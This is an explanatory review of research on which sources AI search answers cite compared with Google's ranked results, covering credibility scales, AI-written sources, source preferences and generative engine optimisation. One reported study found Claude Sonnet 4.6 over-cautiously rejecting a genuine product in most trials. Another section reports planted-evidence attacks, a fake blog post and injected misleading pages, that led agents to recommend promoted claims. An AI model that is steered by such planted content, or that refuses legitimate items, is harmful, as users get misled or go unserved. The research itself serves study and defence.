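The systems covered similar shares of topics despite using different sources. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the topics that came up in any system's output for a query, and calculated the share that each system covered. The AI systems covered between 71% and 78% on average, and Google's first ten results covered 78%. The comparison used only the titles and snippets of Google's results, so a user who opened the pages would have found more. Google's results did better when a query was vague or ambiguous. On the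 queries where the systems agreed least, Google's results covered a median of 67% of the topics, compared with 55% for AI Overviews.

Zhang and colleagues found that 37% of all the domains in their data appeared only in AI answers, while 38% appeared in both AI answers and conventional results. The 37% may overstate how much AI answers add to what users can find, because it pools six AI systems against two search engines, and Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI systems' citations. A query-by-query comparison is more informative. Perplexity cited 41% of the domains on Google's first page, Copilot 18%, Gemini and ChatGPT 12% each, and Grok 6%. These figures depend heavily on how many sources each system cites. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its responses, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. All five systems overlapped less with Bing than with Google, including Copilot, which is part of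 Bing.

### Shopping questions

Overlap with Google is lowest when people want to buy something. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 queries such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" to four AI models with web search. The Jaccard similarity between the domains each model cited and those in Google's top ten averaged 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.13 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.15 for Perplexity Sonar Pro. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o cited no domain that Google listed. The researchers made the queries from 100 templates and ten product categories, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

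In a separate set of 300 queries about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues sorted the sources into company sites, independent media and reviews, and social or community sites. Social and community sites made up 34% of Google's results but only 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. The AI systems' mix of sources also changed much more than Google's depending on what the user wanted. When people were comparing products, 59% to 86% of the AI systems' citations went to independent media and reviews. When people were ready to buy, 52% to 68% went to company sites.

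The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google did. For electronics, the median age was 62 days for Claude, 80 for GPT-4o, 90 for Perplexity and 130 for Google. For cars, the AI systems' medians ranged from 148 to 217 days, while Google's was 493. The researchers could find dates for only 62% of Google's electronics pages and 44% of its car pages, so its true medians could be quite different. Newer pages help someone choosing a phone, but they may not help someone asking about decades of research on a supplement.

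### Which news outlets do AI systems cite?

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from conversations on LMArena between March and May 2025. About 9% went to news outlets. OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets. The top 20 received 67.3% of their news citations, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

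Models from the same company cited more similar outlets than models from different companies did. Yang compared how each model spread its citations across outlets, using a similarity score on which 1 means an identical pattern. Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. The company a user chooses therefore has a large effect on which outlets' reporting they see.

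Yang also reports a "pronounced liberal bias", because left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations and right-leaning ones about 1% or less. Most citations went to centrist outlets, however, and Yang didn't compare the models with a ranked list. Yang cites earlier audits of Google, which also found that it showed more left-leaning sources and that a few outlets dominated its news results. Zhang and colleagues compared AI systems with Google and Bing and found that the AI systems spread their citations slightly more evenly across domains of all kinds, though the difference was statistically clear only for some of them. So we can't assume that AI made news sources more concentrated.

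Outside news, the concentration of sources also varies by company. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that a single site supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's AI overviews, while the top site in Google's Chinese-language AI overviews supplied 6.6%.

AI answers may cite a news site that didn't do the reporting. In *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked the cheaper models from four companies, with web search on, about the topics of 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. Overall, 52% of responses linked to at least one Canadian news site, ranging from 29% for ChatGPT to 69% for Gemini. But only 1% to 16% of responses, depending on the model, named the outlet that had published the article. This rose to between 74% and 97% when the question named the outlet and asked for sources.

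Paywalls made little difference. The models covered at least some of an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of responses about paywalled articles and 70% of those about free ones. They could often cover a paywalled story because another site had a free version. In a manual check, Claude's consumer product gave facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled condo project but credited *Toronto Life*. Bridgman and Owen treat this as a loss for the original newsroom. It may well be, but they didn't test how often a Google search for the same topic would also have led readers to the free version.

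### What holds across the studies?

| Study | AI systems | Ranked list | Queries and date | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google, first page | 11,500 mixed queries, December 2025 | Jaccard with Google, by page: 0.18 and 0.16 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of GPT-4o, Perplexity Sonar | Google, top 10 and top 100 | 4,706 mixed queries, July to September 2025 | 53% of AI Overview domains outside the top 10, 27% outside the top 100 |
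| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro | Google, top 10 | 1,000 "best of" product queries, date not given | Jaccard with Google, by domain: 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot, AI Mode | Google and Bing, first page | 55,936 mostly trending queries, summer 2025 | AI systems cited 6% to 41% of Google's domains |
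| Yang | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | None | 24,069 real conversations, March to May 2025 | Top 20 outlets received 28.5% to 67.3% of news citations |
| Bridgman and Owen | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok (cheaper models) | None | Questions about 140 Canadian articles, February 2026 | 52% of responses linked to a Canadian news site |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another. Still, every study with a ranked list found that most AI systems had limited overlap with Google, whether it counted pages or domains and whether it used APIs or a browser. The AI systems also differed greatly from one another. Both results held across several companies' products, although companies have since replaced many of the models.

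Social and community sites also fairly consistently make up a smaller share of the sources in AI answers than in ranked results. Chen and colleagues found this, as did Kirsten and colleagues for the GPT-4o models, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a large gap in every topic category it lists. On science queries, for example, user-generated content made up 15% of the links in AI Overviews and 56% of those on Google's first page. The main exception is YouTube, which Grossman and colleagues found more often in AI Overviews than in the ranked list.

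Much of the remaining difference depends on the query. In the same data, the Jaccard similarity between AI Overviews and Google's results was 0.24 for debate questions and 0.21 for complex explanations, but 0.14 for local services and 0.08 for product keywords. Chen and colleagues found that overlap was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for lesser-known brands than for famous ones in three of their four AI systems, perhaps because fewer sites discuss them. How often a site is cited also varies by topic. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), OpenAI's search model cited Wikipedia for 74% of music queries but only 35% of business ones. An average over shopping or entertainment queries is therefore a poor guide to which sites an answer about melatonin will cite.

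## Are the cited sources more or less credible than the ranked ones?

Studies have found conflicting results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the sites AI Overviews cited were more credible than those linked elsewhere on the page. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that the cited sites were less credible than those in ordinary results. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues also found slightly less credible sources in AI Overviews.

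Much of the disagreement probably comes from which links the researchers compared with the AI Overview's sources. Those sources score clearly higher than the links on a full results page, half of which go to social media. They score about the same as the first five links and slightly lower than the first link.

### How the rating scales work

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of pages by hand, so researchers usually look up a score for each domain. Many use Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates more than 9,200 media sources. Failed fact checks make up 40% of its factual reporting score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. MBFC also rates sites as high, medium or low credibility. Medium-credibility sites are inconsistently accurate or not transparent enough, and low-credibility sites are questionable or promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

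NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores each one out of 100. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the company uses nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and classes sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

Xu and colleagues used a third scale, called PC1. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, built it from several sets of expert ratings, including MBFC's. No set covered every site, so they estimated the missing ratings from the ones they had. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale that best captures what several measures have in common. PC1 accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings and covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores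 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. (The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings, because NewsGuard does not let others publish them in combined form.)

The expert sets mostly agreed on which sites were better, which is some evidence that the scales measure something real. But the same cut-off can mean different things on different scales. 80% of sites scored below 0.60 in one set and 29% in another, partly because they covered different sites.

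A larger problem is that these scales mainly cover news and media, which leaves many links without a score. In Aral and colleagues' data, MBFC rated only 18.7% of the domains that AI Overviews cited and 20.8% of those in the ranked results. For the melatonin question, a sleep clinic's blog or a supplement seller's site may well have no rating.

When a source has no credibility rating, some researchers assign one based on its general category. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) counts government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, then leaves out whatever still has no rating. This covers more links, but the result depends partly on what the researchers assumed about each category.

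| | Xu and colleagues | Aral and colleagues | Grossman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 55,393 trending searches | 11,372 fixed queries, mostly questions | Nearly 1,000 questions about US politicians |
| Dates | March to April 2026 | October 2024 to November 2025 | About December 2025 |
| Ranked links per page | About 32 | First page, number not given | About 9 |
| Scale | PC1, from 0 to 1 | MBFC, high against medium or low | MBFC, share medium or low |
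| Share with a rating | 60.4% of AI Overview citations, 48.6% of ranked links | 18.7% and 20.8% of domains | About half of sources |
| Result | AI Overviews 0.732, ranked links 0.611 | AI Overviews less credible | AI Overviews 11.4%, Gemini 15.0%, ranked links 10.6% |

### The evidence that AI Overviews cite worse sites

Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Among the sources that MBFC rates, medium or low quality was only 0.8 percentage points more common in AI Overviews than in the ranked results, and the paper reports no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. MBFC doesn't rate the other half of the sources. If medium or low quality were just one percentage point less common among the AI Overviews' unrated sources than among the unrated ranked ones, the overall result would reverse.

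Nearly all of the weaker sources were rated medium credibility. Low-credibility sites made up 0.5% of the rated sources in AI Overviews, 0.6% in Gemini and 0.2% in the ranked results.

Gemini's gap is larger, at 4.4 points. Gemini relied more than the ranked list did on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and on Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Part of the reason may be that Gemini can't cite the well-known publishers that block its crawler, but the study didn't test whether blocking affected the credibility figures.

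Aral and colleagues collected much more data. They gathered 2.8 million sets of results, but these came from only 11,372 different queries, sent repeatedly from up to 243 countries. They report that AI Overviews cited "significantly more low credibility information sources", but give no percentages in the text. With so many results, even a very small difference could be statistically significant.

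"Low credibility" is a broader category here than in MBFC's ratings, because the researchers merged MBFC's medium and low tiers under that label. If their data resemble Grossman and colleagues', most of these sites were inconsistent or opaque, and few promoted conspiracy theories. The paper doesn't report the two tiers separately, so readers can't check whether this is true.

Very unreliable sites are also rare in Google's ranked results, at least on the topics researchers have checked. For searches about LGBTIQ+ topics, *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) reports an average of 0.3 results below NewsGuard's cut-off on Google's first page, compared with 0.1 on Bing's, 1.9 on Yandex's and 2.9 on that of Mojeek, a small British search engine. On that measure, the choice of search engine matters a great deal even without AI. Zhang and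 colleagues found that Bing's sources had better MBFC ratings than those of Google or any of the AI systems. An AI system whose sources look worse than Bing's might therefore look no worse when compared with Google.

### The evidence that they cite better ones

Xu and colleagues analysed 7,583 AI Overviews, which cited a median of eight pages each. The cited sites had higher average credibility scores than the ranked links in all 19 topic categories, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. In health, the cited sites averaged 0.737 and the ranked links 0.645, though only 74 of the AI Overviews were about health. Of the cited domains, 29.8% appeared nowhere else on the results page. Citations to these domains averaged 0.757, compared with 0.724 for the other citations.

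To explain why Aral and colleagues found the opposite, Xu and colleagues first point to the scale, because MBFC's tiers put quite different sites in the same class, while PC1 gives each site its own score. But their check suggests that the scale isn't the main reason. When they repeated the comparison with MBFC's factual-reporting ratings, AI Overviews still scored higher by 0.106, not much less than the 0.133 they found using PC1 for the same links.

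The choice of links matters much more. Xu and colleagues counted every link they captured on the first page, about 32 per query, and 49.9% of these went to social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, compared with 14.2% of the AI Overviews' citations. Facebook scores 0.41 on PC1, so a few links to it can lower an average substantially. Suppose a results page for the melatonin question has three health sites that score 0.90, followed by seven Facebook posts. The average is 0.56, even though someone who opens one of the first three links gets a site that scores 0.90.

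The researchers tested this by comparing the AI Overviews with only the first few ranked links:

| Ranked links counted | Mean score, ranked links | Mean score, AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The AI Overview scores differ slightly from row to row because each row includes only queries with at least one rated link on each side. Only the whole-page difference is large relative to the variation in scores between queries. People mostly open links near the top, so the upper rows are a better guide to what users of the ranked list would read, and in those rows the list does slightly better.

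Even the upper rows don't quite match what users see. Xu and colleagues compared the first few links with all of an AI Overview's citations, but Grossman and colleagues note that an AI Overview shows only three sources until the user clicks for more. None of these studies compares the credibility of those three sources with that of the first three links.

Another check by Xu and colleagues also suggests that social media accounts for most of the whole-page gap. They repeated the comparison using only sites that appear in a set of news ratings by Lasser and colleagues. The average PC1 score for the ranked links rose to 0.827, and the AI Overviews' lead shrank to 0.008. That lead is tiny but still statistically significant, so Xu and colleagues present it as support for their main finding. The most likely explanation for the smaller lead is that the narrower set leaves out Facebook and similar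 platforms, although the paper doesn't list the excluded sites. On a fourth measure, which estimates reliability from how news sites link to one another, the ranked results led by 0.007, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When the comparison covers only recognised news sites, AI Overviews and ranked results look about equally credible, but AI Overviews cite far less social media. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. It probably is for a question about melatonin, since an agency's page is a safer source than a stranger's post. However, about half of the trending searches were about sport, and a team's own Instagram post may be the best source for an injury announcement. PC1 scores whole sites, so the team's post gets the same score as a stranger's post on Instagram. Lin and colleagues set Facebook and YouTube aside in their analysis because people don't usually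 consider them news sites.

### What could explain the rest of the disagreement?

The number of links can't explain everything. With ten ranked links, close to the nine or so that Grossman and colleagues had, Xu and colleagues still found AI Overviews ahead by 0.034. Several other reasons are possible, but none of the papers tests them.

The two studies may have counted different kinds of links among the first ten. Grossman and colleagues collected Google's ordinary results through a commercial service that separates them from the rest of the page. Xu and colleagues saved the links from the page itself, which may have included boxes of videos and social posts that Google places among the results. If those were included, Xu and colleagues' ranked list would score lower regardless of how many links were counted.

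The queries also differ. Trending searches are often about events from the past day, which attract both news reports and social posts. Aral and colleagues took most of their queries from older collections of everyday questions, which the melatonin question resembles much more closely. News sites are also more likely to have ratings, which may be why PC1 covered about half or more of the links in one study while MBFC covered only a fifth in the other. We therefore have the least information about the sites that matter most for everyday questions.

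Between late 2025 and spring 2026, Google may also have improved how AI Overviews choose sources. The dates are consistent with this, but equally consistent with the other explanations. Researchers could test these explanations by running one set of queries on one day, saving each full results page, and scoring it with both methods.

### How many cited pages did AI write?

A site's rating also doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a particular page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written text among the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited. They entered 712 questions about health, politics and the environment through each product's website and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of those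 pages as AI-written.

Copilot cited the highest share of AI-written pages, at 27.8% of its sources, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. By topic, the share was highest for health (16.3%), followed by the environment (13.3%) and politics (11.1%). These shares are of all cited pages, including those the researchers couldn't read, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

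The researchers tested the detector on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, and it wrongly flagged none of them. Its true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that would account for only a small part of the 16%. The detector also caught all 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. It did worse on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, where it didn't flag 31.4% of the articles. The researchers couldn't confirm that AI wrote every article, so the detector may have been right about some of those it didn't flag.

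If the detector missed the same share of AI-written pages among the citations, the real figure would be about 23%, not 16%. This estimate is rough because the 105 articles came from news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites, while the cited pages included government and academic ones. The researchers reasonably treat 16% as a minimum.

The audit had no ranked list for comparison, so it doesn't show that answer engines cite more AI-written pages than a ranked list does. AI-written pages are common enough on the web that Google's ordinary results presumably include some too. An AI-written page also isn't necessarily wrong. The detector flagged some pages on earth.gov and in the US government's archive of biomedical papers, and it might flag a sound paper because a researcher used a chatbot to tidy up the English. But 28 flagged pages came from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered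 research tool" whose homepage says that "accuracy is hard".

Readers would have trouble telling these cases apart. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no statement that the author had used AI. Avoiding a few sites wouldn't help much, because 28% of the domains whose pages the researchers could read had at least one flagged page, and most of those had only one.

### What a site's rating leaves out

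Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a domain score is the same for every page on a site, though the pages are rarely equally good. The New York Times scores 0.86 whether the link goes to an investigation or an opinion column, and a site with a very low score may have reprinted an accurate report from the Associated Press. Some of these errors cancel out in an average over thousands of links, but not for one person reading a single answer about melatonin.

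The scales also measure general publishing standards, and a site can meet all of them and still be the wrong source for a question. Reuters has the top score on PC1, but a Reuters story about a single new study of melatonin is weaker evidence on nightly use than a review of all the studies. The health agency's page on jet lag would get the same score as its page on long-term use. In the questions about politicians, AI Overviews cited congress.gov less often than the ranked list did, and cited the New York Times and Politico more often. The official site is the better source for a politician's voting record, whatever the newspapers' ratings.

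Some credibility ratings measure prestige more than reliability. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which combine several lists, give the maximum score to all 892 university domains taken from a ranking of the world's leading universities. Universities publish a lot of careful work, but the ranking measures academic excellence, and nobody checked whether the pages on those sites were accurate.

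Popularity is an even weaker substitute. Facebook is one of the most popular sites in the world and scores 0.41, yet Grossman and colleagues take the ranked list's preference for popular sites as a sign that it favors reputable ones. In the comparisons with Google, both Aral and colleagues and Grossman and colleagues found slightly or somewhat less credible sources in AI Overviews than in ranked results. But Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ranked results did, while Grossman and colleagues found that they did so less often. A sleep research society's page on nightly melatonin use might have few visitors and no credibility rating, and still be the best source available.

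## What makes a model prefer one source to another?

The audits so far show which sites AI answers cite but not why, because a page could be missing either because the search didn't return it or because the model didn't choose it. Some researchers have started to separate these causes by giving a model a fixed set of pages and changing one thing at a time, such as the pages' order or the names attached to them. Their results suggest that the search matters more than anything on the page, and that among the pages it returns, models favour those that closely match the question, often from familiar names.

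### Being found and being chosen

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used their own monitoring platform to send 651 questions about US home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from June to September 2026. They then repeated the questions through the API of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, which let them record which pages each search returned and in what order.

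In these repeats, the model cited only pages that had appeared in its search results. In the chat histories that users donated, about 5% of cited links did not appear in the search results, though those records may have been incomplete. The model received 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

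Some pages received far more citations than others on the same website. How often the search returned a page and how often it ranked the page in the top five accounted for 32% of this variation in ChatGPT's citations. Fourteen features of the page itself, including its length, age and how well it matched the questions, accounted for only 2.8%.

The pages that a search ranks first may also be the best ones, so Chen and Koudas tested the effect of position separately. They gave each model eight real sources for each of 100 questions, turned search off, and rotated the order so that every source appeared in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers wherever it appeared. ChatGPT's model therefore has something like the bias towards the top link that researchers found in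 students, but Gemini's results show that language models don't have to have this bias.

A model's preferences can affect which sources the search finds, because the model writes the queries. When ChatGPT's model had recommended a brand from memory for a question, it included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. A model that associates sleep advice with one famous clinic might search for that clinic by name when someone asks about melatonin, and so find more of the clinic's pages.

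### Equally plausible facts under different labels

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models treat the type of source as evidence by removing almost every other cue. They took fictional people, buildings and events, changed one detail of each, such as a date of birth, and gave the model both versions as tables. The model then answered a multiple-choice question about which detail was right.

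The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed one table to, say, an invented government agency and the other to an invented newspaper, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They ran 7,440 such pairs in both orders on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

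Repetition overrode this order. When the researchers showed one social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the social media version. They also switched when the two copies came from different users. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single copy, the models stayed with the government's table. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models much more than the number of users who agreed.

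Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Extra training worked better. In one small model, combining it with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

Invented facts help isolate the effect of the source, but they make the test less realistic. In ordinary use, a model answering the melatonin question would already know something about melatonin, and real pages rarely differ in only one detail. The models tested were also fairly old and did no searching. Still, forcing them to choose doesn't explain the results, because when the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models rarely picked it and the ranking of sources stayed mostly the same.

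### Names the model already knows

When sources have real names, what a model has learned about those names can affect its choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Larger models clearly preferred some outlets, and mostly the same ones.

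The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. This could help explain why Yang found so few citations to right-leaning news sites, although the experiment had no search stage.

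Some of these preferences are sensible, because a journal's name can be useful evidence about a paper the model has little time to assess. When Khan and colleagues asked for seminar readings, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but only 19% of the time for computer vision. The harder question is whether a familiar name can outweigh better evidence on the page.

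*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that did their own searching. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select some of them or search again. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the site's name. The researchers rotated the list of results so that they could compare those that met the same requirements at the same position.

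Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, selecting its items 11 to 25 percentage points more often than an average site's. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

These preferences could also lead agents to worse choices. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it neither favoured nor avoided either site.

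The 68% doesn't measure the effect of the name alone. The judge saw only a title and a short text, so some of the "worse" items may have been better in ways the judge didn't count. When Song and colleagues hid the sites' names and addresses, the average scores of favoured and avoided sites each moved about 6 points towards neutral, so part of the preference remained. To isolate the name, they swapped the labels on pairs of items that met the same requirements. In shopping, agents chose items labelled with a favoured site 19 to 65 points more often than the same items labelled with an avoided one. The gap was 9 to 21 points for academic papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation, where the difference was not statistically clear for every model.

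Agents seemed to use the site's name partly to fill in missing information. If a listing had no price, an agent might pick a favoured shop, assuming it was usually cheap. When the same suitable price was added to both listings, all five models tested chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the agents that the shop had no bearing on the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

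Training can both create and reduce such preferences. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from two invented shops, one of which had the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. The models also had an existing preference for Amazon over a rival, choosing it 54% to 63% of the time. This preference almost disappeared when the researchers instead trained them on data in which Amazon and the rival each had the better product half the time.

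Chen and Koudas found that brand names changed models' product rankings much more than revealing who had published the supporting text. They gave models fixed descriptions of competing products and told them that the brand names were random. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one brand and 39% under another. A publisher's name may matter more when models judge journalism, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, than when they recommend an internet provider.

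### Can publishers write their way into the answer?

Website owners have a strong interest in these preferences. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or changing pages so that AI answers cite them, much as owners have long adapted pages to rank higher in Google. The best-known claim about GEO is that it can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, explains where the number comes from. In a 2024 experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for a question and rewrote one of them. They measured each page's share of the words in the answer, with less weight for words that came later. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%:

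relative gain = (27.2 − 19.3) ÷ 19.3 ≈ 41%

The page was already among the five sources, so the experiment did not test whether a search would have found it. The shares add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added references instead of quotations, the fifth-ranked source gained 115% and the first-ranked source lost 30%.

Some later experiments also found gains from rewriting pages. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers rewrote pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited, then told ChatGPT to fetch either the original or the new version. It cited the new versions 48% of the time and the originals 39%. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports consistent gains on systems built on Gemini, GPT and Claude, with rewriting rules that the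 researchers' software had learned from the systems' behaviour.

General recipes have done much worse. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that most methods were largely ineffective and that moving a page higher in the list given to the model worked significantly better. According to Martinez, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area in their main experiment produced a clear improvement, and none of those was in question answering. Gains also shrank as more competing pages used the same method.

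Rewriting can make a page harder to find. Martinez describes a test by Kim and colleagues that covered the search stage as well as the answer. Optimising only the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited.

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models two pages that differed in a single feature and recorded which one the answer cited first. Across 252,000 trials, relevance to the question and position in the list had the largest effects. A stated price and a recent date consistently helped a page get cited first, signs of trustworthiness helped a little, and formatting hardly mattered. But *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports that formatting changed the number of citations in a more realistic search with more sources. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both may be right.

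A lot of advice to publishers also rests on misleading comparisons. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. The difference disappeared when they compared pages on the same website (−3.4%, not statistically significant), because frequently cited websites used such blocks more often. But even within one site, pages received about 14% to 16% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their title or best paragraph matched the questions.

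Even that result differs by engine. A better-matching title was associated with 17% more citations from Gemini but no difference on ChatGPT. The two engines also cited different kinds of site for the same questions, with internet providers' own websites receiving 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, concluded that AI search overwhelmingly favours independent media over companies' own sites, but that doesn't hold for ChatGPT here.

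Results may also not hold from one version of a product to the next. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded what happened inside the ChatGPT website across several model versions. In the faster "Instant" mode, ChatGPT 5.2 sent more than one query in 100% of recorded runs, ChatGPT 5.3 in 6% and ChatGPT 5.5 in 31%. A page's position in the search results was a better predictor of citation for 5.5 than for 5.3. Google's results and OpenAI's API together returned only about a quarter of the pages that the website cited, so experiments through an API may poorly reflect what ChatGPT users see.

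There is also little evidence that GEO brings visitors. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some pages, but visits to the pages they had left alone had already grown 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. For a health agency, the best-supported advice is to answer the question about nightly melatonin use directly, on a page that search systems can find.

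### When someone plants the evidence

The same openness lets people promote false claims. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote an article on his personal website about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wanted to see whether a blog post was enough to change what AI tools told people. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini later recognised his supposed talent.

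Gizmodo also points out that hardly anyone searches for this topic, which made it easy to dominate. A ranked list would probably have included Germain's page too, since nothing else covered the contest. Planting a claim about melatonin would be harder, because the page would have to compete with health agencies, journals and newspapers.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, studied higher-stakes questions. They added misleading pages to stored search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then checked whether agents recommended what the pages promoted. Averaged over 13 models, the agents did so in 13.4% of cases. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models from the same company can differ, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 12.5%. Because the misleading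 pages were already in the search results, these rates don't measure how often users receive such recommendations in practice.

Warning the agents about unreliable sources lowered the rate in all three models tested this way, but never to zero. Caution also led to errors. In a small extra test about add-ons for an AI assistant called OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine product or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, even though nobody had planted anything.

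Repetition had a different effect here than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to endorse a claim when the same source appeared several times, but much more likely when several apparently separate sources agreed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. In both studies, however, agreement that came from a single hidden author could change the model's answer.

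### Which human shortcuts do the models share?

People also favour results near the top, names they recognise and official institutions, and they tend to believe a statement more after hearing it twice. The models in these experiments used all of these cues, to different degrees. This is to be expected, since they learned from text that people wrote.

People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to signs of careful work. Most of the historians in the lateral reading study gave the splinter group's article credit for its list of references. *Generative Engine Optimization* describes experiments by Wan and colleagues in which scientific references and a neutral tone had little effect on which of two conflicting pages a model agreed with. Relevance mattered much more, and putting the question at the top of a page made the model more likely to agree with it. A model could therefore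 favor a seller's page that opens with the user's question over a cautious review of melatonin research. Khan and colleagues found that models also treated some credentials inconsistently and could judge an outlet differently depending on whether its age was given as a founding year or a number of years.

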